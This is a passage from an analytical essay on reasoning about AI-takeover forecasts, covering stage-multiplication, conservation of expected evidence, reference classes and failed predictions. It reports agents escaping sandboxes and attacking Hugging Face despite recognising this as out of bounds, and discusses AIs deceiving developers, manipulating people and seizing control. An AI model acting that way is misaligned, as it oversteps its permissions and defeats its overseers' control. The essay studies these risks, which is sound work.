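Finally, people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so they tend to give each stage a moderate one. Ten stages at 80% each multiply to 11%, and twenty to about 1%. Anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, and a skeptic who wants a low number will be tempted to do so. To match the market in March 2016, a forecaster would have had to give Trump's last two stages about 80% and 90%. Yudkowsky remarks that those figures would have sounded very overconfident without a market to back them up.

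He advises people not to reason in stages at all, which goes too far. Some events do need many things to go right, and it is valid to calculate the chance that all of them happen by multiplying the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

Yudkowsky called one of Jeff Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replies that he had made each figure conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one likely path to revival. He adds that businesses use the method all the time. For example, they predict how many website visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step, which works much better than guessing the total. He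 also suggests that two supposed failures are too few to show that the method does more harm than good.

That seems fair, but websites are an easy case. A business can count how many people who reached the last page went on to pay, but there are no comparable data on whether AIs that deceive their developers go on to defeat armies. The conditional figures for takeover have to be imagined, and Kaufman agrees that this is the method's weakest point. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how the same difficulty arises in Kaufman's own example. By Kaufman's figures, the chance that a person gets frozen and stays frozen without mishap is about 3%. If that did happen, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make the technology to revive people more likely. To estimate the later steps correctly, Kaufman would have had to think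 of that explanation, and every other, in advance.

The same dispute arose over *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplies together the probabilities of a series of steps in software, hardware and politics. A reader objected that cheaper computing and a huge expansion of chip production would probably arrive together. The authors replied that they had allowed for this. Their 46% estimate for the expansion of chip production assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded, and would have been much lower otherwise. They had at least avoided the crudest version of the mistake, though whether they raised the figure enough is a matter of judgment.

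### Stages on both sides

People who fear takeover also multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first released in April 2021). He broke the danger into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table paraphrases the premises.

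| By 2070 | Chance, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AIs that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
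| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The fifth row is takeover itself. Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "disturbingly substantive", so skeptics aren't the only people who use this method, even if it tends to produce low numbers.

He also tried to guard against the mistakes Yudkowsky describes by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. He treats his total as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two because AIs might cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true.

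The total is also very sensitive to its inputs, ranging from about 1% to about 40% when Carlsmith used figures from the low and high ends of what he found plausible. Others in the debate disagreed about whether any error made the total too high or too low. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report's reasoning but calls 5% "much too low". By May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate was above 10%.

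In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog used stages to argue for a lower figure. He assigned probabilities to five things that might save us: 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods do so if ordinary training fails, 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the AIs down, and 20% that the AIs could not defeat us. Disaster requires all five to fail, so his estimate of disaster is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

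Max Harms, who works on alignment at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had expected the charge and answered that he had made each figure conditional on the other safeguards failing. Harms thinks that saying so is not enough, and he seems to have a point. The blogger gives ordinary training a 70% chance of making AIs safe. If it fails, the problem has turned out to be harder than he expected, yet he gives better methods the same 70% chance. That could be right, since the methods are better, but lowering their chance to 40% doubles the chance of disaster to 5.2%.

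Harms also shows how easily dividing a forecast into stages can produce a frightening number instead of a comforting one. If we divide the next hundred years into one-year stages and give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each, which sounds cautious enough for a single year, the chance of extinction over the century is 63%. But a civilisation that had lived safely alongside superintelligence for sixty years would have learned a good deal about how to do it, so its chances in the sixty-first year should be much better than in the first.

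So several modest obstacles can together make takeover unlikely, but only to the extent that each could still stop AIs that had overcome the others. A skeptic can test this by asking how likely AIs would be to fail at the last obstacle on her list if they had already hidden their intentions for years, won the trust of governments and acquired weapons. If she would have given up hope long before that point, the last few obstacles add very little safety.

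### Conservation of expected evidence

In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman had led a wicked life, that proved her guilt. If she had led a good life, that proved it too, because witches try to appear virtuous. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses Spee's account to introduce a rule that follows from the definition of probability. For any claim H and any possible evidence E,

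P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

Your estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. So if seeing a piece of evidence would raise your estimate, failing to see it must lower your estimate.

Consider a skeptic who puts takeover at 5%. She thinks that a certain obstacle has an 80% chance of falling in the next year, and that if it does she will move to 6%. The rule then fixes where she must go if the obstacle holds:

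0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × *x* = 5%, so *x* = 1%.

She will probably move up by one point, balanced by a small chance of moving down by four. If she says she would stay at 5% after a year without a failure, her estimates are inconsistent. The average of her future estimates would be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 5%, or 5.8%, and that should be her estimate now.

Both sides of the takeover debate are tempted to reason like Spee's accusers. Some people who fear takeover count every escape from a sandbox as a warning, and every quiet month as a sign that the AIs are biding their time. They may be right that a quiet month means little, but then they must have expected escapes anyway, so an escape shouldn't change their estimate much either. A skeptic makes the same mistake if she treats a sandbox that holds as proof that containment works, and one that fails as proof only that its owner was careless.

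### Failures that people see coming

Someone who expects an obstacle to fall should therefore take most of the failure into account before it happens. Suppose a skeptic's 2% estimate of takeover depends on robots being clumsy. She thinks robots are 90% likely to be good with their hands by 2040, and says that if they were, she would put takeover at 10%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.9 × 10%, or 9%. Since her three numbers are inconsistent, she could raise her estimate to 9%, or decide that skilful robots are less likely or less worrying than she said.

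Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) is about people who make this mistake. He noticed that whenever a company released an impressive new model, many people who hadn't been worried about AI became worried. Those who were surprised by the model had good reason to change their minds. But many others had expected AI to improve at about that rate, and still didn't worry until they saw it happen.

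He thinks this is because distant dangers don't feel real, and his example is GPT-6, which was still hypothetical in 2023. Suppose you think GPT-6 has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while the model is still years away, you may put the chance of catastrophe from a scary smart GPT-6 at 20% rather than the 50% you will give later, which makes your estimate 18%. When the model comes out and is scary smart, as you expected, your estimate jumps to 50%.

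Carlsmith believes he did this himself. In his report he gave advanced AI a 65% chance of arriving by 2070 and catastrophe a 5% chance. These figures implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that things would be fine. When he thought about what those machines would be able to do, he realised he would be much more frightened than that.

The same arithmetic limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. Since today's estimate is an average of future ones, and none of those can be below zero, the chance that your estimate will ever grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*. If you are at 1%, you should think it at most 50% likely that you will ever be at 2%, and at most 10% likely that you will ever be at 10%. For people with very low estimates this is a demanding standard. Carlsmith takes the example of the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at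 one in five million. Anyone who holds that number has to be 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.2%. (Thorstad has since called his figure too generous, and doubts that estimating the risk makes good sense at all.)

Carlsmith applies this to people who say they will take the danger seriously once a leading scientific journal does. Suppose a paper there would raise your estimate of the danger to 1%, and you think there is a 10% chance one will appear. Your estimate should already be at least 0.1%. The rule also applies to downward changes, so a person who is 99.99% sure of doom has to think it less than 1% likely that any future evidence will lower their estimate to 99%.

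A good reasoner can still sometimes predict which way her estimate will move. Carlsmith gives an example that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You know that if there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down the river will say so. You should therefore be 80% confident that you will pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign and become more worried, even though you will probably survive.

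A skeptic may be in the same position. If she thinks that very powerful AI will probably arrive and will probably turn out to be harmless, she can expect to grow more worried as it approaches and much less worried afterwards. But the failure of one obstacle should raise her estimate of a takeover only from 8% to 10%. If her estimate rises to 50%, she either learned something else along the way or never really held those two beliefs.

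The advice to move early applies only when you expect your future opinion to be better informed than your present one. People who are afraid of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think so now. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then, though he grants that this is a judgment call.

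### When no update is due

A skeptic is sometimes right not to change her estimate at all when an obstacle falls, most clearly when she was already certain that it would. This is rarer than people claim, since the fall may seem certain only in hindsight. Anyone who says "I always expected that" should be able to point to an estimate that already allowed for it.

She can also keep her estimate if she never thought the obstacle was binding, as in the last column of the table of skeptics. Refuting an argument she never used shouldn't change her mind. Many people who doubt takeover never believed that software is harmless because it is only software, so a break-in at Hugging Face doesn't weaken their case.

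An event should also move an estimate only once, however many times it is counted or reported. Bayes' rule allows people to multiply likelihood ratios only when each piece of evidence adds something to the rest. The 19 actions that AISI counted in July 2026, for example, were mostly one episode. Suppose that such an episode deserves a ratio of 1.2. Someone who treated the actions as 19 separate episodes would multiply their odds by 1.2¹⁹, or about 32, and raise their estimate from 2% to 39%. Counting them as one episode would raise it to 2.4%. Similarly, a reader who adjusts her estimate a little after every newspaper article about the same incident will end up far from the estimate the incident justifies.

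Large swings back and forth every time the news changes are a sign that someone is reacting to the news more than to the evidence in it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worked out how much movement consistent beliefs allow. Someone at 20% can't think it more than 2/3 likely that she will move to 30%, and someone at 30% can't think it more than 7/8 likely that she will move back. The chance of making that round trip ten times is therefore less than half a percent.

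A failure may also provoke a response that makes up for it. Carlsmith expects AIs to misbehave in alarming ways before they can do anything irreversible, and expects people to react with recalls, laws and perhaps bans. He notes that accidents at nuclear power stations did much to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. If small failures that lead to real improvements are as common in futures where people stay in control as in those where they don't, the likelihood ratio for such a failure is 1. This reasoning doesn't cover OpenAI's quick patch in early July 2026, because the patch was not a real improvement.

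Sometimes an estimate should change much more than new evidence justifies, because it was a bad estimate to begin with. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it. By the rule about doubling, he should have thought an increase that large was less than 50% likely, and he isn't sure he learned enough in the meantime to explain it. He could have defended the old number for consistency or looked for an event to justify the new one, but he thinks it is better in such cases to "just say oops".

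## Can a new objection be judged by the failure of earlier ones?

Suppose a skeptic raises an untested objection, such as that no AI could run a chip factory, and an opponent replies that skeptics always say this kind of thing and keep being wrong. The opponent has offered no evidence about chip factories and is arguing from a reference class: most objections of this kind have failed, so this one probably will too. That estimate can be no better than the choice of class and the list of cases behind it.

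### The reference class problem

Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can classify the same thing in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. Suppose a woman of 60 who smokes and runs marathons wants to know her chance of reaching 85. It might be 55% among women of her age, 35% among those who smoke and 75% among those who run marathons. She belongs to all three groups, and all three figures could be accurate. We could look only at women of 60 who do both, but there may be too few of them to provide a useful record.

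Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief. So the opponent can't avoid the problem by saying that the estimate was only an opinion.

Two participants in a 2025 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum drew different conclusions from AI's record. One felt that arguments about what AI will find hard had "often aged poorly", and had already lost a bet that no AI would win a gold medal at an international programming olympiad before 2027. The other agreed about chess, Go, StarCraft and other narrow tests, but said that for practical work, such as driving cars or replacing people on assembly lines, "the AI skeptics have been right". The self-driving company Cruise had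 closed, and several companies, including Tesla and Rethink Robotics, had tried and failed to automate factory work.

The two participants mostly agreed about the cases but disagreed about which ones to count. If nine out of ten objections about tests had failed, but only two out of ten about practical work, the failure rate would be 90% for tests, 20% for practical work and 55% for both together. Running a chip factory is practical work, so the skeptic would use the 20% rate. But the opponent could reply that AI succeeds at tests first and will succeed at practical work next. Since that exchange, driverless taxis have become a large business, and some of the second participant's cases look more like delays than failures.

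Choosing whom to trust raises the same difficulty. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* says that the median forecast for AGI is later among AI experts or superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) than among users of one forum.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when there are a great many predictions to check, though they can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can find out whether its figures are right on average for smokers, runners and many other groups at once. There are too few objections to AI takeover to check them this way.

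### When a record is enough

Past cases sometimes justify ignoring the details of a new one. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work, the students said one day before the deadline. If such a student explains why this time will be different, we can reasonably disregard the explanation. Yudkowsky compares such a case to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

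Yudkowsky thinks judging a new case by earlier ones is reliable only if the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. In an earlier exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005), he asked for data close to "independent and identically distributed" and complained that people tend to pick analogies after deciding what the result should be. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require such data. Hanson seems right that a loose comparison can still be useful, since weather forecasters learn from storms that differ in many ways. But looser comparisons provide weaker evidence, and two people who each pick their own can argue indefinitely, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis".

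Bottleneck objections cover very different subjects. "It has no hands" is about machines, "we would notice" is about institutions, and "nobody could talk me into it" is about one person's willpower. An objection about chip factories has little in common with the last two except that it also names a bottleneck.

### Failures get noticed

People can overestimate how often obstacles fail because a sandbox that fails makes the news, while one that holds for another day does not. Suppose that ten obstacles have fallen and 40 have survived a serious test. If people hear about all ten failures but only two of the survivals, they will think that 83% of obstacles fall (ten in twelve), when the true figure is 20% (ten in 50).

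The objections about containment and reach are also a biased sample, because they are the ones AI companies happened to be testing. Even so, only three of the seven objections in the earlier table were refuted as stated, and two of those only for the kind of system tested.

Some of the bias runs the other way. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission in May 2026, but the public heard nothing about it until July. Companies have obvious reasons to keep quiet about such incidents. Skeptics also can't count an obstacle as having held if it was never tested.

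### Easy obstacles fall first

The usual way to turn an unbroken record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and you began with the uniform prior, the chance that it will happen next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

After seven obstacles out of seven have fallen, the rule gives the eighth an 8/9 chance of falling, or 89%.

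Suppose there are ten obstacles, seven that any competent AI will overcome and three that no AI ever will. The seven are overcome first. The true chance that the next obstacle will be overcome is then zero, but Laplace's rule gives its highest estimate so far.

The rule fails here because it assumes that the order in which obstacles are tested is unrelated to their strength. If the order were random, the chance that the first seven would be exactly the seven soft ones would be 1 in 120, so seven failures in a row would be good evidence that few or none of the obstacles were hard. But if soft obstacles are always tested first, the first seven will fail whether the other three are hard or soft, so those failures are no evidence about the other three.

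Obstacles probably fall in an order closer to easiest-first than to random. AI models improve from one generation to the next, so the obstacles that take the least ability to overcome should fall earliest. People also mostly run cheap tests. By the end of 2026, agents had escaped from software sandboxes, but no AI had kept a power station going without human workers. A high jumper who has cleared seven bars doesn't have an 8/9 chance of clearing the eighth, because the officials raise the bar each time.

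A skeptic should be careful with the comparison to a jumper, because AI gets better every year. I stipulated that three of the obstacles were hard, but in reality nobody can tell just from seeing an obstacle still standing in 2026 whether it will stand forever or be the next to fall. The record of past failures may help answer that question if we use it to estimate how quickly AI is improving rather than what fraction of obstacles fall. For example, seven failures in two years would be more worrying than seven in forty.

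### One good objection may be enough

Skeptics can also be right that a takeover would fail even if most of their objections are wrong. Suppose an AI would have to overcome ten obstacles to take over, and has a 90% chance of overcoming each one, independently of the others. On average it would overcome nine of the ten, so the objections are individually unreliable. But its chance of overcoming all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so takeover is still more likely to fail than to succeed.

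This example is generous to the skeptic, since it assumes that the obstacles are independent and that every route to takeover faces all of them. Even then, she would be entitled to some confidence in her conclusion but not in any one of her ten reasons for it, because she can't tell which objection will turn out to be correct.

### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar inference for more than forty years. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, since otherwise their success would be a miracle. Laudan (1981) replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* by listing theories that worked well in their day but referred to things we no longer believe in. These things include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston (which burning objects were supposed to give off), caloric (a fluid supposed to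 be heat) and the aether supposed to carry light. Laudan thought that for every successful old theory whose main terms still refer to something real, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

Many philosophers have argued that because past successful theories turned out to be false, our own successful theories are probably false too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction. A similar argument can be made against the skeptic's next objection to AI takeover. Earlier objections were plausible and turned out to be false, so the next plausible objection is probably false too.

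Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers a more modest reading of Laudan, on which Laudan shows only that success is not a reliable sign of truth and makes no forecast. For that he needs enough counterexamples, but not a representative sample. The equivalent claim about bottleneck objections is that finding one convincing is not a reliable sign that it is correct. The AI-box games give us some reason to accept this claim, but it doesn't imply that the next objection is probably wrong.

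The forecast is more ambitious, and critics have attacked it in several ways. One complaint is that Laudan picked his examples because they had failed. Norton, a philosopher of science who thinks the induction fails on every count, reports that Moti Mizrahi instead used a random number generator to draw 40 theories and 40 laws from an inventory of past science. Mizrahi found that scientists had abandoned 15% of the theories and 12.5% of the laws. The complaint applies fully to bottleneck objections, since nobody seems to have compiled a list of them and sampled it at random. But such a sample might not favour the skeptic. Mizrahi's figures may be low partly because people are more likely to remember a theory, and to call something a "law", if it has lasted.

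Another criticism, which Saatsi takes from Marc Lange, concerns turnover. If a company's ten-member board has changed 240 times in ten years, a new member might expect to be out within months, but all 240 changes may have involved one seat while the other nine members stayed. Saatsi thinks this does no damage to Laudan, whose conclusion is about truth and not about which theories scientists will replace. The skeptic's opponent, however, is predicting which obstacles will be overcome, so Lange's point applies. The escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all involved the same kind of obstacle, the test environments of AI developers, so another twenty like them would be poor evidence about whether an AI could run a chip factory.

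Peter Lewis has argued that even a good test can have a bad record if very few of the claims it is used on are true. Suppose skeptics made 1,000 objections that named no real obstacle and 50 that did, and a careful reader accepted 10% of the bad ones and 90% of the good ones. The reader accepted 100 bad objections and 45 good ones, so most of the accepted objections later failed even though the reader's judgment was sound. If the next thousand objections are half good and half bad, the same reader will be right about 90% of those they accept. Saatsi replies that nobody can say what belongs in the pool of theories that were both false and unsuccessful. For AI takeover, that pool would presumably have to include every bad objection posted on any forum. Lewis's argument shows how skeptics could have good judgment despite a poor record, but they can't use it to find out whether they do.

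Realists have also tried to shorten the list of failed theories that count against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, some count only theories from mature sciences, while others defend only the parts of old theories that later ones kept. Laudan objected that realists tend to define a mature science as one whose new theories preserve the old ones, which makes the defence nearly empty. A skeptic runs the same risk if she dismisses failed objections as never having been serious. To avoid it, she needs to decide what makes an objection serious before she knows whether it fails.

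Norton credits Stathis Psillos with perhaps the most damaging reply to the pessimistic induction, which is that it ignores the evidence we have now. Chemists shouldn't give up the oxygen theory of combustion because the phlogiston theory failed, since the evidence for oxygen is so much better. Norton concludes that past failure "counsels caution" in assessing that evidence but can't replace it. Some objections to takeover can also be judged on direct evidence. People can check Steckler's claim that most US military equipment has no internet connection, and an agent's escape from a sandbox has no bearing on it. But few claims about what future machines will be unable to do are nearly as well supported as the oxygen theory. The record of similar objections should count for more when the direct evidence for an objection is weaker.

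We still need a reason to think that objections have anything in common beyond their form. Norton cites Elay Shech, who looked for a fact about science that would justify reasoning from old theories to new ones, and found that methods, scientists and styles of explanation had all varied too much. The case for reasoning from old bottleneck objections to new ones is stronger, because several of the old ones failed through recognisable mistakes, such as assuming that future machines would be like familiar ones or overlooking a way round the bottleneck.

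The second mistake resembles one that the philosopher Kyle Stanford finds throughout the history of science. In his view, scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because they had not thought of another that fitted their evidence just as well, and the other theory often replaced it later. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. It applies to the premise that an AI would *need* X, because that premise is true only if X has no alternatives, including ones nobody has thought of.

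Even experts can fail to think of ways around a bottleneck. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

### "No blockers"

Answering every objection on a list does not by itself show that an AI could take over. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point about AGI in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He often meets people who think AGI could arrive at any time because researchers have removed the things that used to block it. He replies that bridges "don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight"; somebody has to know how to build one.

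Benson-Tilsen is equally wary of the claim that "we just need X", where X might be memory or self-play (an AI training against copies of itself). When researchers produce some form of X, people conclude that the last blocker has gone, but this X is often much weaker than the one they had imagined. AlphaZero, for example, learned through self-play, but he thinks the self-play of human children is far richer. We should be similarly careful about obstacles to takeover. An agent that has escaped from one company's sandbox can perhaps escape from others like it, but may be unable to escape from a better one.

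Benson-Tilsen grants that having no blockers is sometimes enough to expect success. He credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the point that things that grow tend to succeed unless something stops them, which is how farmers could breed better animals while knowing almost nothing about how the animals worked. An engineer designing a slightly different version of a familiar part can also assume it will work unless there is a visible problem. In a market with many competitors, somebody will usually find a way to do whatever is feasible. Benson-Tilsen thinks the animals' genes and the engineer's experience are stores of earlier success, and that AGI has no such store to draw on.

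Takeover is a mixed case. Unlike a bridge, an AI that wanted control could look for a way to get it, much as OpenAI's agents looked for a way into Hugging Face. Removing an obstacle would help such an AI a great deal. But the AI would have to exist, want control and be good enough at the search, and refuting objections doesn't establish any of this.

### Arguments that prove too much

We can also reject an argument without a record of earlier failures, by showing that it would prove something absurd. Häggström does this with an argument by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. In a video clip, Hattiangadi points out that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build machines smarter than us. If people knew those operations, she argues, they would already have built such machines. She concludes that the prospect of machines doing this is "purely speculative" and gives no rational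 basis for concern.

Häggström answers that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Nobody knows exactly how to build any technology that doesn't exist yet, so by the same reasoning we should ignore all of them. Economists would have no basis for predicting growth, since they expect most of it to come from new technology. President Roosevelt would have had no reason to take an interest when Einstein and Szilard wrote to him in August 1939 about the possibility of nuclear weapons.

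One such consequence is enough to refute the argument, even if nobody had ever used the argument before. Hattiangadi's conclusion could still be true, because she was discussing claims that AI will overtake us by 2030, and someone could doubt those for better reasons. Häggström also accepts a milder version of her point, quoting Nassim Nicholas Taleb's observation that a Stone Age forecaster who could describe the wheel would already be well on the way to building one. That is a good reason to be humble about forecasts in both directions.

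Bottleneck objections share a valid form, so this method can't be used to reject them all at once, but it does work against some of the reasons people give for thinking that AI can't get X. For example, "No machine has ever done it, so no machine will" would have ruled out every machine that ever did something new.

But the method also works against the opponent from the start of this section. If "people said that about earlier obstacles too" were enough to defeat an objection, it would also defeat physicists' claim that nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine, since people used to say the same about flying machines. The physicists' claim still stands because it rests on the conservation of energy, which has nothing to do with why people were wrong about flying.

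### What a new objection has to show

A new objection can also avoid being discounted for the failure of earlier ones if it doesn't repeat their mistakes. Its author should be able to show three things.

The objection that an AI can't take over without X holds only if the AI needs X on every route to takeover, including routes nobody has thought of. The skeptic therefore needs a reason that covers those routes too, just as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines that nobody has designed. Some claims about AI meet this standard. For example, every computer uses energy, so any AI that runs on computers needs a power supply, whatever its plan.

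The skeptic must also say how long X will stay out of reach, and why. Showing that it always will requires something like a law of nature, but showing that it will until at least 2035 may require only facts about how long people take to build factories, and that can still be worth knowing. An objection without a date usually rests on what machines can do today, which is the mistake Turing described in 1950.

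Finally, the skeptic must name in advance an observation that would refute her objection. Otherwise, after a robot has picked up a cup, she could decide that she meant something else by "hands". People must also be able to make the observation in time to act on it, so it is useless for her to say that only an actual takeover would change her mind.

An objection can pass all three parts of this test and still be false. Passing means only that people should judge it on its own evidence. An objection that fails may still matter, since an obstacle that blocks most routes makes takeover harder, even if not impossible.

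### Two objections put to the test

Before 2002, Yudkowsky kept hearing the objection that people could keep an AI isolated in a computer where it could do no harm. To be fair to the people who made it, we should judge it using only what they could have known then.

The objectors had not shown that every route to takeover required an AI to escape its box. Businesses were already connecting their computers to the internet because connected computers were more useful, so it was easy to foresee that somebody might deliberately put an AI online. In Yudkowsky's account, the objectors also didn't say how long people would keep AIs isolated or who would pay for it. The objection did better on the last part of the test, because two of the objectors agreed to AI-box games that could, and did, prove them wrong. It failed the other two parts, so it deserved suspicion long before any agent got out of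 a sandbox.

The objection that an AI can't keep its own hardware running without people has not failed. Every AI needs electricity and eventually new chips, whether its plan is familiar or one nobody has thought of. The objection therefore passes the first part of the test as an objection to extinction, but not to takeover, because an AI that left people alive could use human workers.

It is less certain how long AI will depend on human labour. Robots have trouble with dexterity, clutter and stuck bolts, so it is easy to defend the claim that they won't replace human workers by 2030. The claim that they never will is much harder to defend, because no law of nature requires a human to do the work. The skeptic could say that her objection would be refuted if a power station and a chip factory ran for a year, repairs included, without human labour. She should specify that remote staff count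 as human labour, or she will end up in the same argument that people have about Waymo's remote staff. Robots would probably have to do this at one site before they could do it everywhere, so there should be some warning.

To turn this into an objection to takeover, the skeptic would have to argue that an AI could not get people to do the work by paying, deceiving or threatening them. That is a different objection, and she would have to test it separately.

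## Have the arguments for expecting takeover failed as often?

People who expect an AI takeover have also made some embarrassing errors. If the failure of earlier bottleneck objections is a reason to be suspicious of new ones, then we should also be suspicious of new arguments for takeover, to the extent that earlier ones failed in similar ways.

### Early dates and sudden jumps

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) collects bad predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who with Nick Bostrom did the most to spread worry about AI. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. According to Garfinkel, this expectation was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build a superintelligence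 before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010".

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described the future as "a brain in a box in a basement". A few programmers with little computing power would find some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to rewrite its own code, and it would soon be far beyond any human. Hanson thought computing power and data mattered more, and the history of AI since then has mostly supported him, because companies now train their best models with enormous amounts of both. But Hanson also praised Cyc in that debate, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.

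In another famous failed prediction, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but that is only part of the job. Hinton made much the same mistake as the car executives who promised driverless fleets. His prediction was not about takeover, which he began to warn about publicly only in 2023, but anyone who relies on his judgment of how soon AI will replace people should take it into account.

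Garfinkel acknowledges that he cherry-picked his examples and that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Richard Ngo, who also researches AI risk, replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who break new ground, since those with clean records have mostly made no big claims. Garfinkel answered that whether Yudkowsky is an original thinker and whether his probabilities deserve extra weight are separate questions. That seems right, and the probabilities matter. Preventing extinction by a pandemic makes a difference in half of possible futures if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but in only one in 10,000 if the chance is 99.99%, as one commenter took Yudkowsky to believe.

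These failures count most against people whose case depended on the failed premises. Garfinkel notes that early presentations of the danger usually began with the sudden jump, because it would give one AI the chance to overpower everyone else. Many people in the field have since dropped that premise. Karnofsky's argument from a huge population of AIs, for example, needs neither a sudden jump nor nanotechnology. People can reasonably change their argument, but losing the old one should lower their estimate of the risk, other things being equal. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and by 2022 he put it close to 100%. The failure of the basement scenario can't justify that increase, though he may have had good reasons for it.

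### Would machines understand what we want?

Critics often say that MIRI expected machines not to understand human values, and that chatbots have proved MIRI wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, calls this a straw man of MIRI's view and makes a more careful criticism.

An AI can fail to do what you want because you described your goal badly, or because it doesn't care about your instructions. Barnett argues that MIRI used to think both problems would be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, you ask a genie to get your mother far away from a burning building, and it throws her out. In 2017 his colleague Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. But GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when Barnett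 wrote, generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said. It could also judge whether a described outcome was good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. So the first problem looks easier than MIRI had suggested, and Barnett thinks its staff should have become somewhat more hopeful, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

MIRI usually answers that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. The July 2026 incidents give this some support, since OpenAI's agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Others reply that by "human values" MIRI meant what people would want after long and careful reflection, which nobody can find out by asking a chatbot. A third reply is that Bostrom predicted AIs would seem safer as they got smarter, until they were strong enough to stop obeying.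 He did predict this, but anyone who thinks a weak AI's obedience is not evidence should also be careful about how much they infer from its disobedience.

MIRI did get one thing wrong, by its own admission. In 2010 someone wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early. If an AI learns to understand us long before it could overpower us, we have time to use that understanding to make it safer. In the terms we applied to the skeptics' objections, this weakens the claim that we could not tell an AI what we want.

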